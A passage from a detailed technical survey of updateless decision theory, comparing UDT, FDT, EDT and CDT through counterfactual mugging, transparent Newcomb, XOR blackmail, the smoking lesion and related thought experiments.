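"FDT" was ambiguous too. In the 2021 exchange, Demski said that FDT may or may not be updateless, and that the updateful version is basically TDT. Bensinger replied that FDT was not meant to include TDT. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had taken FDT to be an updateless form of CDT. Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares had intended to leave open the choice between causal interventions and conditional probabilities, but that the paper did not make this clear.

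### Garrabrant's negative property

In a LessWrong discussion, Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, distinguished "UDT" from "updateless". He called UDT a specific proposal and accepted a description of it as maximising expected utility over policies, adding that the agent must not update when it picks the policy. By "updateless" he mostly meant anything that does not perform Bayesian updates and forget the other possible worlds when it makes an observation. He described this as a negative property, the lack of updating.

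Garrabrant does not require an updateless agent to maximise expected utility, and he has written against the assumption that agents should. The usual argument for maximising expected utility depends on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the gambles are otherwise identical. In effect, its preference about what happens if a coin lands tails should not depend on what would have happened on heads.

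An updateless agent chooses its responses to heads and tails together, and might care about how the two outcomes combine. Another contributor to LessWrong argued that such an agent makes only one decision, so it has no other decisions to be consistent with, and there is no reason for its preferences to take the form of expected utility.

This description makes the term much broader. It covers, for example, an agent that never updates and ranks policies by their worst possible outcome. In counterfactual mugging, the worst outcome of paying is −$100 and the worst outcome of refusing is $0, so this agent refuses, even though it still considers the worlds where the coin landed heads. Garrabrant also suggested replacing "updateless" with "the kind of mind that might get counterfactually mugged", which would exclude this agent.

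Demski usually includes expected utility in the definition. In a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had criticised FDT, Demski described UDT's standard as "evaluate expected utility of policies according to the prior". This adds a way to rank strategies to Nesov's definition, but it still doesn't specify how to calculate the expected utility of a policy that affects copies or predictors.

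### Two problems that not updating leaves unsettled

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. In the twin version, the other player is an exact copy of the agent in the same situation. Neither player observes anything before choosing, so there is nothing to update on, and a policy is a single act. An updateful theory and its updateless counterpart therefore recommend the same act.

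Whether an agent cooperates with its twin depends on its account of consequences. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p dollars and defecting 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects, whether or not it is updateless. As in the earlier case with two buttons, both copies of a UDT1 agent receive the same input, so the agent compares $2 with $1 and cooperates. FDT agents also cooperate, and so do EDT agents that are confident their twin will match them. In AlephNeil's version, the agent cooperates if whoever draws the tree makes the twin a robot that copies the player's strategy, and defects if the twin's move is independent of that strategy. Nesov's definition does not determine whether the agent cooperates.

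UDT1 gives no general answer if the players are not exact copies. In 2009, Dai discussed a sequential version in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If the second player doesn't update on what it sees, the correlation between their choices can remain. But if it has enough computing power to simulate the first player exactly, calculating the move removes its uncertainty and therefore the correlation, so it should defect. The first player expects this and defects as well. Whether this happens depends on how the mathematical intuition works. An agent can thus lose the correlation by calculating a fact, even if it never updates on an observation.

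The smoking lesion is the earlier smoking problem with a lesion in place of the gene. It also has no relevant observation, so on LessWrong's reading a UDT agent does whatever an EDT agent would do. The simple calculation for EDT favoured abstaining, but Demski, among others, holds that EDT and CDT agents behave alike in this problem. An FDT agent smokes because it intervenes on its decision function, which does not affect the lesion.

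AlephNeil also concluded that a UDT agent smokes. He reasoned that Dai's agent controls its own source code, so it should ignore any supposed influence of the lesion on that code. His tree therefore treats the lesion as a move by nature. A reader who otherwise admired the post thought that reframing the problem this way "seems like cheating". The result depends on how he drew the tree, and the instruction not to update plays no part in it.

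An argument for UDT from either problem therefore supports its account of consequences, not its lack of updating. UDT cooperates with a twin because of that account, which an updateful TDT agent shares. Testing the effect of not updating requires a problem such as counterfactual mugging, in which an observation rules out worlds that still depend on the agent's choice.

### How usage has moved

The emphasis of the LessWrong entry has changed. In January 2024, according to its revision history, the entry still described UDT as a response to the need to treat the agent as part of the world in which it decides. It mainly contrasted UDT with CDT, and said the best agent was the one with the best algorithm across all world-histories. An addition from the preceding few years called UDT very similar to FDT, but claimed that FDT lacked the correction made in UDT1.1. This was misleading, because agents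 choose policies in the form of FDT that its authors prefer.

By January 2025, editors had rewritten the LessWrong entry to open with dynamic inconsistency, the conflict between what an agent wants now and what it would have committed to earlier. The entry now attributes this fault to both CDT and EDT, and says the best agent is the one whose policy is best by its prior beliefs. The editors also dropped the claim that UDT is similar to FDT, and they now use Soares's remark about Dai and FDT to support a contrast with TDT. The rewrite would change a reader's idea of what is central to UDT from the agent's place in the world to the lack of updating.

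Recent writers have not settled on one use of the term. The entry lists a March 2025 post whose title refers to "existing UDTs" and Demski's November 2025 post *Geometric UDT*. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski wants friends who are not yet convinced of UDT to see its appeal, but he does not claim that it is the perfect decision theory.

Two LessWrong discussions from July 2026 differ especially widely on what the term means. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* separates the question of updating entirely from the choice between EDT and CDT, and suggests that a person can adopt the updateless attitude by resolving to act as they would have committed themselves to act. In the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, one contributor describes UDT1 as something like EDT that takes account of the exact algorithms agents run. The same contributor says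 that UDT1.1 includes even the order in which the program searches through policies, that any departure from the specification makes it a different theory, and that humans probably cannot run UDT1.1.

| Use of the term | What it specifies | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's algorithms | Original weights; logical consequences of the output | Cooperate with an exact copy | Depends on the mathematical intuition |
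| Choice of a whole strategy (Nesov) | A policy for all observations | Open | Open |
| AlephNeil's lesson | Unconditional expected utility in a given tree | Depends on the tree | Smoke, in his tree |
| EDT applied to policies (LessWrong) | Prior; conditional probabilities | Cooperate if the choices are correlated enough | Same as EDT |
| Relative of FDT (Bensinger) | No update; control of the decision function | Cooperate | Smoke, if the agent uses causal graphs |
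| "Updateless" as a property (Garrabrant) | No update | Open | Open |

From here on, "UDT1" and "UDT1.1" refer only to Dai's two algorithms, and "updateless" describes any theory that evaluates acts or policies by the prior. "Updateless EDT" means any version of EDT that computes conditional expected utility from the prior, and this report specifies each time whether that version ranks acts or policies. All of these theories maximise expected utility unless otherwise stated. "UDT" without a number appears only in descriptions of other people's work.

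## Updatelessness as a property that any decision theory can have

An agent that does not update still needs a way to work out what would happen under each option. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) treats this problem as separate from updatelessness and describes Dai's theory as a combination of two ideas. The first is policy selection, which means choosing a whole policy, as in UDT1.1. The second is the logical counterfactual, in which the agent evaluates an option by supposing that its algorithm returns that option everywhere the algorithm runs, including inside copies and predictors.

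### Two blackmail problems

Soares and Fallenstein, both then at MIRI, used two blackmail problems to show what each idea contributes. In one, counterfactual blackmail, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has the agent's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, during which the agent can stop it by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

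Once the virus is out, a CDT agent loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A CDT agent that selects policies chooses "refuse if blackmailed" over "pay if blackmailed". The policy of paying costs $100 million, while the policy of refusing costs nothing because the researcher then never releases the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by selecting policies, because it can always select the policy of doing whatever an updating agent would do. This is true of expected utility calculated from the prior, but the agent can still do worse in a particular case. For example, if the researcher misjudged the agent and released the virus anyway, refusing would cost the agent an extra $50 million.

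In retro blackmail, the researcher instead predicts from a copy of the agent's original source code, and the agent can modify itself after the researcher obtains the copy but before the researcher decides. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect how the copy behaves. If p is the probability that the researcher releases the virus, paying has an expected cost of p × $100 million and refusing has an expected cost of p × $150 million. Because p is the same in both cases, even a CDT agent that selects policies will pay. If the agent is certain that the copy would not adopt a modification to refuse, it would spend up to $49 million to avoid being modified that way.

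With a logical counterfactual, the agent supposes that its algorithm chooses to refuse, which means that the copy refuses too. The researcher then has no reason to release the virus, so the agent refuses. Policy selection was enough in counterfactual blackmail, but in retro blackmail the agent needs both policy selection and logical counterfactuals.

Policy selection is also the older of the two in the philosophical literature. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies. They also mention that in 2010 Christopher Meacham published a procedure similar to Dai's.

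### Garrabrant's three axes

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant placed decision theories in a cube with three axes, each with two positions:

- **Evidential or causal:** whether the agent evaluates an option by conditional probabilities or by something like Pearl's "do" operator.
- **Updateful or updateless:** whether it uses everything it has observed or only a prior.
- **Physical or algorithmic:** whether it regards itself as one physical object, or as an algorithm that it controls wherever it runs.

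Garrabrant thought FDT was mainly about the last of these. He said people around MIRI and LessWrong generally favoured updatelessness, but disagreed more about evidence and causation. Demski considered both questions open. He thought one could reasonably hold that updatelessness is doomed, and look for another way to make agents pay Omega.

Demski also split the physical–algorithmic axis into three positions. An agent might evaluate the act of one instance of itself, the same act performed by all its instances, or a policy. He pointed out that someone can accept that they control all their copies and still find transparent Newcomb confusing. The predictor in that problem responds to what the agent *would* do on seeing a full box, which is part of a policy. Someone who thinks only about acts may therefore conclude that the problem is badly defined.

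An agent can evaluate policies without being updateless. Carlsmith asked for a case where an agent that updates but evaluates policies chooses differently from one that does not update at all, and Demski answered with counterfactual mugging. An agent that has seen tails and updated can still compare the policies "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails", but it now gives heads a probability of 0, so it selects the policy of refusing. Demski thought that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory worked like this, with an agent that controls its copies and policies but still updates.

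### Decision rules in a causal graph

MacDermott and colleagues turned this informal scheme into formulas. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In Newcomb's problem, the variables are the agent's act, the prediction and the utility, and arrows run from the act and the prediction to the utility. Neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, so the graph also needs something to explain why they match.

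A *mechanised* causal graph supplies this by giving each variable a second node, called its mechanism, which sets how the variable's probabilities depend on the other variables that affect it. The mechanism of the act is the agent's decision rule. When there is only one decision, the decision rule is the same as a policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the act, and a chain of arrows runs from the decision rule through the prediction's mechanism to the prediction. The act and the prediction match because both depend on the same decision rule. In transparent Newcomb, another arrow runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees what the predictor has done.

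A "do" operation on a variable cuts the arrows coming into it and leaves those going out. If the agent intervenes on its act, this cuts the act's link to the decision rule, so the prediction doesn't change. If the agent intervenes on its decision rule, the change carries through to both the act and the prediction.

In a physical graph, the arrows stand for ordinary causation. MacDermott and colleagues also use *logical-causal* graphs, in which intervening on an algorithm changes its output everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, it makes little sense to imagine only one of them showing a different sum.

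With two levels of updating and three accounts of consequences, there are six theories. Each picks the act a or rule r with the highest value, where x is what the agent has observed:

- EDT: E[U | act = a, observation = x]
- CDT: E[U | do(act = a), observation = x], in a physical graph
- updateful FDT: E[U | do(act = a), observation = x], in a logical-causal graph
- updateless EDT, ranking policies: E[U | rule = r]
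- updateless CDT: E[U | do(rule = r)], in a physical graph
- FDT: E[U | do(rule = r)], in a logical-causal graph

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as choosing only the rule's output for the current observation. MacDermott and colleagues simplify this by having FDT choose the whole rule.

Their verdicts on three problems are:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
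| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT (policies) | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

All three updateful theories lead to two-boxing in transparent Newcomb, and all three updateless ones lead to one-boxing. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the choice depends on the theory's account of consequences, and making the theory updateless does not change it.

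### What each policy earns in transparent Newcomb

The agent in transparent Newcomb can see either a full box B or an empty one, and can take one box or both in each case, so it has four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time about what the agent does on seeing a full box, the policies are worth, by the prior:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
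| One box | Both boxes | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| One box | One box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

An updateless agent follows the policy in the top row. EDT and CDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, so their expected winnings are $11,000. (MacDermott and colleagues also give $11,000, though their printed sum omits the extra $1,000 in the full-box case and comes to $10,990.) Before the predictor makes her prediction, either kind of agent should be willing to pay up to $979,010 out of its expected winnings for a way to bind itself to the best policy.

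An agent can get the same result without binding itself if it reliably does what it would have wanted to commit to, because the predictor will usually foresee that and fill the box. MacDermott and colleagues use this to motivate updatelessness. In their graphs, unlike an EDT or CDT agent, such an agent evaluates rules instead of acts and does not condition on what it has seen. Neither change is enough for a CDT agent in this problem.

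Suppose first that the agent evaluates rules but still conditions on its observation that box B is full. The two rules for taking only box B when it is full are worth $1,000,000 each, and the two for taking both boxes when it is full are worth $1,001,000 each. What a rule prescribes for an empty box no longer affects its value. The agent picks one of the rules for taking both boxes, so it acts as it would have if it had compared acts.

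Now suppose a CDT agent ignores its observation but still evaluates acts. Intervening on the act cuts its connection to the decision rule, so the probability that box B is full is the same for both acts. The agent still takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does when box B is opaque. The EDT case is more complicated because an act is evidence about the rule that produced it.

MacDermott and colleagues say it is somewhat difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which evaluating rules makes a difference while the agent still updates. Everitt, Leike and Hutter had already constructed one in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), for an EDT agent that faces several decisions in a row. In the problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and makes them ill. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent doesn't, it may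 later meet a kitten, which it can pet or leave alone. Petting the kitten is evidence of having the parasite.

An EDT agent that evaluates one act at a time learns something about the parasite only when it meets a kitten, so at the start its risk looks high enough to justify seeing the doctor. An EDT agent that evaluates its whole future policy reasons that it would leave a kitten alone if it met one, and takes this as evidence that it is probably healthy. It therefore skips the doctor, even though it may never meet a kitten. Both agents update on everything they observe, and they disagree only because one treats its future choices as evidence now. Updating usually cancels the effect of evaluating policies when an agent has a single decision to make, but not necessarily when it has a series of decisions.

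### Updateless CDT

Updateless CDT also one-boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, where box B is opaque. This is odd, because the agent observes nothing relevant to update on. MacDermott and colleagues remark that updatelessness can matter only when an agent chooses a policy with different acts for different observations, yet CDT and updateless CDT differ in this case.

The difference arises because an updateless CDT agent intervenes on its decision rule rather than on its act. The predictor based her prediction on that rule, so intervening on it changes the prediction, which intervening on the act does not do. The probability that box B is full is therefore 0.99 under a one-boxing rule and 0.01 under a two-boxing rule, the same numbers that an EDT agent uses.

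MacDermott and colleagues describe how to measure the two quantities by experiment. To find the value of an act for CDT, an experimenter would tell each agent to perform a randomly chosen act that the predictor could not foresee. To find the value of a rule for updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign decision rules at random, which in Newcomb's problem would have to happen before the predictor examined the agents. Updateless CDT therefore picks the rule that the agent would have wanted to have when the predictor examined it.

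An ordinary CDT agent would pay to bind itself to one-boxing. Everitt and colleagues let it spend $300,000 on a contract under which it forfeits $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the offer comes before the prediction, the agent signs. The contract makes one-boxing its better option, so with a 99% accurate predictor it expects $990,000 minus the fee, or $690,000, instead of $11,000. An updateless CDT agent expects $990,000 without a contract.

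Everitt and colleagues also prove that a CDT agent has the same expectations whether it evaluates its next act or its whole future policy. This does not contradict the verdict for updateless CDT, because they define intervening on a policy as intervening on each act it prescribes, and none of those acts affects the predictor's earlier prediction. A causal agent that chooses policies will one-box only if its policy existed early enough for the predictor to examine it.

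The twin prisoner's dilemma has no such arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version in which each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, where cooperating corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind and the twin's cooperation corresponds to box B being full. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

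An updateless CDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. In the physical graph, its decision rule is a cause of the prediction but not of the twin's decision rule. The two rules match because both come from the same source code, and intervening on the agent's rule changes neither the source code nor the twin's rule. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so both twins defect and get $1,000 each.

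An FDT agent supposes that the code itself compiles differently, which changes both rules, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. An EDT agent makes the same comparison because it treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's. Both agents get $1,000,000, although the EDT agent is not updateless.

Updateless CDT treats Newcomb's problem and the twin case differently, so its choice also depends on how a predictor works. If the predictor examines the agent itself, the agent's rule affects her prediction and it takes one box. If she runs an older copy of the agent's code, she has in effect consulted a twin, and the agent takes both boxes. Her accuracy could be 99% either way. Counterfactual and retro blackmail differ in the same way, so a CDT agent that selects policies refuses to pay in the first and pays in the second. An FDT agent treats the two methods of prediction alike.

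FDT has its own difficulty here, because nobody knows how to measure the effect of a logical intervention. An experimenter can assign different rules to different agents, but cannot make one algorithm return a different output everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn the probabilities it needs.

### Updateful FDT

Updateful FDT is the opposite of updateless CDT. The agent updates on what it sees but treats its choice as determining its algorithm's output everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest drawing its graph with the arrow between act and rule reversed, so that choosing an act changes the rule and, through it, what copies and predictors do.

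An updateful FDT agent cooperates with its twin and takes one box when box B is opaque. When it can see the million, it takes both boxes, because it has already conditioned on the prediction. For the same reason, it would refuse to pay Omega. MacDermott and colleagues did not know of any earlier account of updateful FDT, but Demski had described it in 2021 as basically timeless decision theory, which dates from about the same time as Dai's algorithm.

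Updateful FDT and EDT give the same verdicts on all three problems in the table, so distinguishing them requires another case. MacDermott and colleagues suggest XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail. An agent gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether there is a scandal sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse, and not otherwise. The message explains all this. For an EDT agent that has received it, paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. The agent therefore pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

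According to MacDermott and colleagues, updateful FDT "intuitively" gives a different answer from EDT, since the scandal does not depend on the agent's algorithm. But under their formula, the updateful FDT agent pays, as the EDT agent does. With the arrow reversed, intervening to refuse makes the agent's rule one of refusing, and the predictor sends the message to such an agent only if there is a scandal. Since the formula also conditions on having received the message, the probability of a scandal becomes 1. Intervening to pay makes it 0 in the same way. The EDT agent assigns the same probabilities.

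To refuse, the agent must instead first use the message to estimate the probability of a scandal, then keep that estimate fixed while it considers each act. Refusing is then better by $100 million whatever the estimate is. Updateful FDT therefore needs a more detailed account of how to combine observing and intervening. FDT avoids this particular problem because its formula contains no observation.

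### From three axes to two

Garrabrant's cube has eight positions, but MacDermott and colleagues keep only six. They drop the separate choice between a physical and an algorithmic view of the agent for evidential theories because they think it makes no difference there. Learning what an agent will do here and now is evidence about what similar agents do in similar situations, and vice versa. The choice matters for causal theories, so MacDermott and colleagues represent it as two kinds of causation, physical and logical.

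Dai's theory is hard to place in this scheme. In the cube, it would be evidential, updateless and algorithmic, and removing the last axis should make it the same as updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues class it with FDT instead. They say Dai intended an evidential theory, but that UDT seems to disagree with updateless EDT about problems such as the smoking lesion. They add that UDT and FDT are hard to compare because neither has a formal definition, and that both theories appear to be meant to capture the same kinds of dependence.

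This reasoning fits poorly with their case for removing the axis. If an algorithmic view makes no difference to an evidential agent, it cannot explain why Dai's theory and updateless EDT would recommend different choices about smoking. One possible reply is that Dai's theory is not really evidential, but Dai has said that he specified it by conditioning. Another is that the algorithmic view does matter, because it affects what the agent counts as relevant evidence. An agent that thinks of itself as an algorithm may ask how common the lesion is among agents whose algorithm recommends smoking. Statistics about ordinary smokers, who smoke because they crave it, may be poor evidence about that. But a careful EDT agent with a physical view of itself could notice the same thing, and then the two agents would make the same choice about smoking. The axis would then be redundant, but the reason for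 classing Dai's theory with FDT would also be lost.

The other two axes may not be fully independent either. Garrabrant said in the 2021 exchange that an ideal Bayesian agent would make the same choices under EDT and CDT once both were updateless, and that making them differ requires "cheating" by giving the agent strange beliefs. He was thinking mainly of agents that regard themselves as algorithms. The table is consistent with his claim for those agents, since updateless EDT and FDT give the same three verdicts, but not for agents with a physical view, because updateless CDT still defects against a twin.

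## Evidential decision theory applied to whole policies

The most direct way to make EDT updateless is to have the agent rank policies instead of acts and leave its observations out of the calculation. The agent picks the policy π with the highest

E[U | policy = π],

computed from the prior. Call this theory policy-level EDT, and call the version that updates ordinary EDT.

To use the formula, we need to define what the agent supposes when it supposes that it follows π. Everitt and colleagues, whose agents still update, use the set of all histories in which the agent's acts agree with the policy. If a decision never comes up in a history, that history agrees with every policy about that decision. Suppose that rain is 50% likely and lowers the agent's utility by 10, and that hopping home in the rain lowers it by 1 more. The agent thinks it would hop with probability 0.01. Among the histories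 that agree with "hop if it rains", only about 1% contain rain, because all the dry histories count and almost none of the wet ones do. The policy of hopping therefore appears to make rain less likely.

Everitt and colleagues noticed this danger and answered that an agent would not stick to most such policies, because once it is raining the improbable act is usually not the best one. But that answer relies on the agent re-evaluating its options after seeing the rain, which an updateless agent does not do. Policy-level EDT therefore needs the definition that MacDermott and colleagues use, in which the agent's decision rule is a variable with a value in every possible world, including dry ones, so that being an agent that would hop in the rain is no evidence about the weather.

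### Counterfactual mugging

Omega's problem needs this definition too, since the $10,000 depends on what the agent would do in a situation that does not arise when the coin lands heads. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The agent starts from the prior, which gives heads and tails one half each. Its policy is no evidence about the coin, so these numbers stay the same throughout.
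2. It supposes that its policy is to pay if asked. The probability that Omega predicts payment is then 0.99.
3. On heads, it expects 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900. On tails, it loses $100. The average is $4,900.
4. It supposes that its policy is to refuse. On heads, it expects 0.01 × $10,000 = $100, and on tails it loses nothing. The average is $50.
5. It selects the policy of paying. The coin lands tails, Omega asks for the money, and the agent looks up what its policy gives for this observation and pays.

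In step 2, the agent treats its policy as evidence about the prediction, just as an ordinary EDT agent treats its act as evidence in Newcomb's problem. The calculation uses no causal claims.

### XOR blackmail

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that applies EDT to whole policies pays, while an ordinary EDT agent refuses. The results are reversed in XOR blackmail, the earlier example of a threat about a company scandal ("XOR" is the term in logic for "one or the other but not both"). There, the ordinary EDT agent pays and the policy-level agent refuses.

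In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a certain letter. In the letter, he explains that he sends it if and only if either the house has termites or she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, but not both. She receives the letter. In his encyclopedia entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, since it is not what people normally mean by the word. The predictor did not put the termites there and does not threaten to.

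An ordinary EDT agent who has received the letter pays, as in the scandal version, because she would rather learn that she is losing $1,000 than that she has termites.

A policy-level EDT agent works from the prior, which gives termites a probability of, say, 1%:

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
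| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 | −$10,000 |

She refuses, because the chance of termites is the same in both rows and the policy affects only which homeowners get letters. Among 10,000 homeowners who would pay, about 100 have termites and the other 9,900 each send the predictor $1,000. Among 10,000 who would refuse, about 100 also have termites, but nobody sends him anything.

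So her policy and the termites are independent under the prior. The letter depends on both, and once she conditions on it, each becomes evidence about the other. An ordinary EDT agent pays because of this correlation, although the correlation exists only among people who have received the letter. Before any letter arrives, the same agent would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refusing. In the scandal version from Soares and Fallenstein, where the chance of a scandal is 0.4%, the policy of paying has an expected cost of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for refusing.

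The result does not depend on a perfect predictor. If he is wrong 1% of the time, whichever policy the homeowner has, the expected cost is $10,980.20 for paying and still $10,000 for refusing. An ordinary EDT agent holding the letter still pays, because she gives termites a probability of one half if she refuses and about 1 in 10,000 if she pays.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Policy-level EDT gets XOR blackmail right because the unwanted correlation comes from the update. Other correlations are already in the prior, and the smoking lesion is the standard example. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of its carriers a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking does not cause the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

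In a simplified version of the smoking lesion problem, the act reveals the lesion completely, so the probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Abstaining has a news value of $990,000 and smoking has a news value of $11,000. Because there is no observation to update on, policy-level EDT agents abstain, as ordinary EDT agents do, and give up $1,000 without gaining anything.

Defenders of EDT usually reply with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. The lesion has to influence smoking somehow, presumably by producing a craving (the "tickle"), and an agent can notice a craving before deciding. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that 95% of those with it and 5% of those without it feel the craving. An agent who feels it assigns a probability of 0.95 to having the lesion. If the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, she learns nothing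 more about the lesion from whether she smokes. Her chance of cancer is 94.1% either way, so smoking is worth $60,000 and abstaining $59,000, and she smokes.

Policy-level EDT can reach the same answer without the update that conditioning on the agent's craving seems to require. The craving is an observation, so a policy can prescribe different acts with and without it. The lesion affects whether she feels a craving but, by assumption, not which policy she follows, so her policy is no evidence about the lesion. Under the prior, "smoke if I feel a craving" is worth $500,500 and "never smoke" is worth $500,000.

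Policy-level EDT therefore handles the case if the lesion causes smoking through something the agent can observe. But if the lesion changes how she turns observations into acts, her policy is still evidence about whether she has it, so dropping the update does not help.

The tickle defence also has a drawback, noted by Yudkowsky and Soares, which is that it can produce a version of EDT that smokes but takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent who already knows the disposition that the predictor examined learns nothing about box B from her own act. The defence does not change EDT's choice in XOR blackmail, where an ordinary EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays, even if she knows in advance that she will.

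Another reply is that the lesion problem contradicts itself. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not correlate with the lesion. For the statistics to be accurate, the agent must live among people who decide differently from her, and she must not know it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that her probabilities mislead her. The encyclopedia entry *smoking lesion* calls the problem needlessly confusing and recommends the version with a parasite and a kitten instead.

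### Robots that do not know what they like

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski tries to repair the problem. (A steelman is the strongest version of an argument.) Demski was sympathetic to policy-level EDT. He thought it plausible that the examples that seem to need causal reasoning really need the right updateless perspective, and he had given up XOR blackmail as an argument against EDT for that reason. He wanted to know whether any example would still need causal reasoning once viewed from that perspective.

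Factories have built two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers get 10 units of utility from smoking. The others lose 1 if they smoke, because they have to buy something to smoke. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of those robots, whether or not they smoke. Any robot loses 100 if it is destroyed.

The robots know all this, but not which type they are. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utility function to choose an act. The belief module has no access to the utility function or to the workings of the other module. This rules out the tickle defence, because the robot can learn about its tastes only from what it does. Every robot also acts at random with a small probability ε.

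Suppose the robots follow EDT. Those that dislike smoking smoke only when they act at random. If the smoke-lovers did the same, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would all have reason to smoke. But if they all smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence that the hunter was coming, and they would have reason to stop. So they smoke only some of the time, about 1.5% with ε at 1%. About 60% of the robots that smoke are then smoke-lovers, compared with 50% of those that abstain. The extra 10 percentage points of risk, at 100 units each, exactly cancel the pleasure of smoking.

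CDT smoke-lovers smoke because they put the chance of destruction at one half whether or not they do, which makes smoking worth −40 and abstaining −50. The hunter destroys the same robots in either case, but the CDT smoke-lovers first gain 10 units from smoking. Demski adds that an updateless version of EDT does no better, because a robot could not usefully choose from a position of greater ignorance. He concludes that this problem seems to require CDT.

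Readers replied in several ways, and one used the same design to argue against CDT. Suppose that the robots no longer mind being destroyed, but that smoking later makes a smoke-lover ill, so that smoking is worth +10 to it if the hunter comes and −90 if he does not. A CDT smoke-lover that thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover values smoking at −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that robots of the other type would never choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and the hunter will come. It therefore smokes and gets +10.

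Another reader defended CDT with a different version of the story. A magic sword helps good people and torments evil ones, and nobody knows which kind they are. If half of all people are evil, leaving the sword alone seems sensible. Someone who felt a warm glow at the thought of wielding it might take that as a sign of goodness, but the problem rules out this kind of introspection. Demski found both sides intuitive. He wanted a theory in which agents cannot control their own utility function by acting but can still use the information that an act provides. He sketched a rule for this, but it did not work.

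The reader who had modified the example traced the problem to the robot's utilities. The robot uses its act to estimate the probability that it is a smoke-lover, but then scores every outcome with a smoke-lover's utilities, even outcomes in which it is the other type. If it instead scored each outcome with the utilities of the type it is in that outcome, both types would do the same calculation and choose the same act, so the act would carry no information about type. With Demski's original numbers, all the robots would smoke, since half of them gain 10 and half lose 1. The drawback is that this includes the robots that dislike smoking.

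One reader suggested that if a robot could choose a program that consults its true utility function, both types of robot might agree to turn themselves into CDT agents. Demski answered that a robot that dislikes smoking would expect this to leave it worse off, since for all it knows its successor would smoke. It would rather program its successor to dislike smoking, but that choice would itself be evidence about its type. The reader accepted this answer.

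The steelman shows that policy-level EDT can get a correlation wrong in a consistent problem, provided the agent doesn't know something that helps determine its policy. It doesn't establish a general need for CDT, because Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and that he has no example with a sensible design.

### Policies with zero probability

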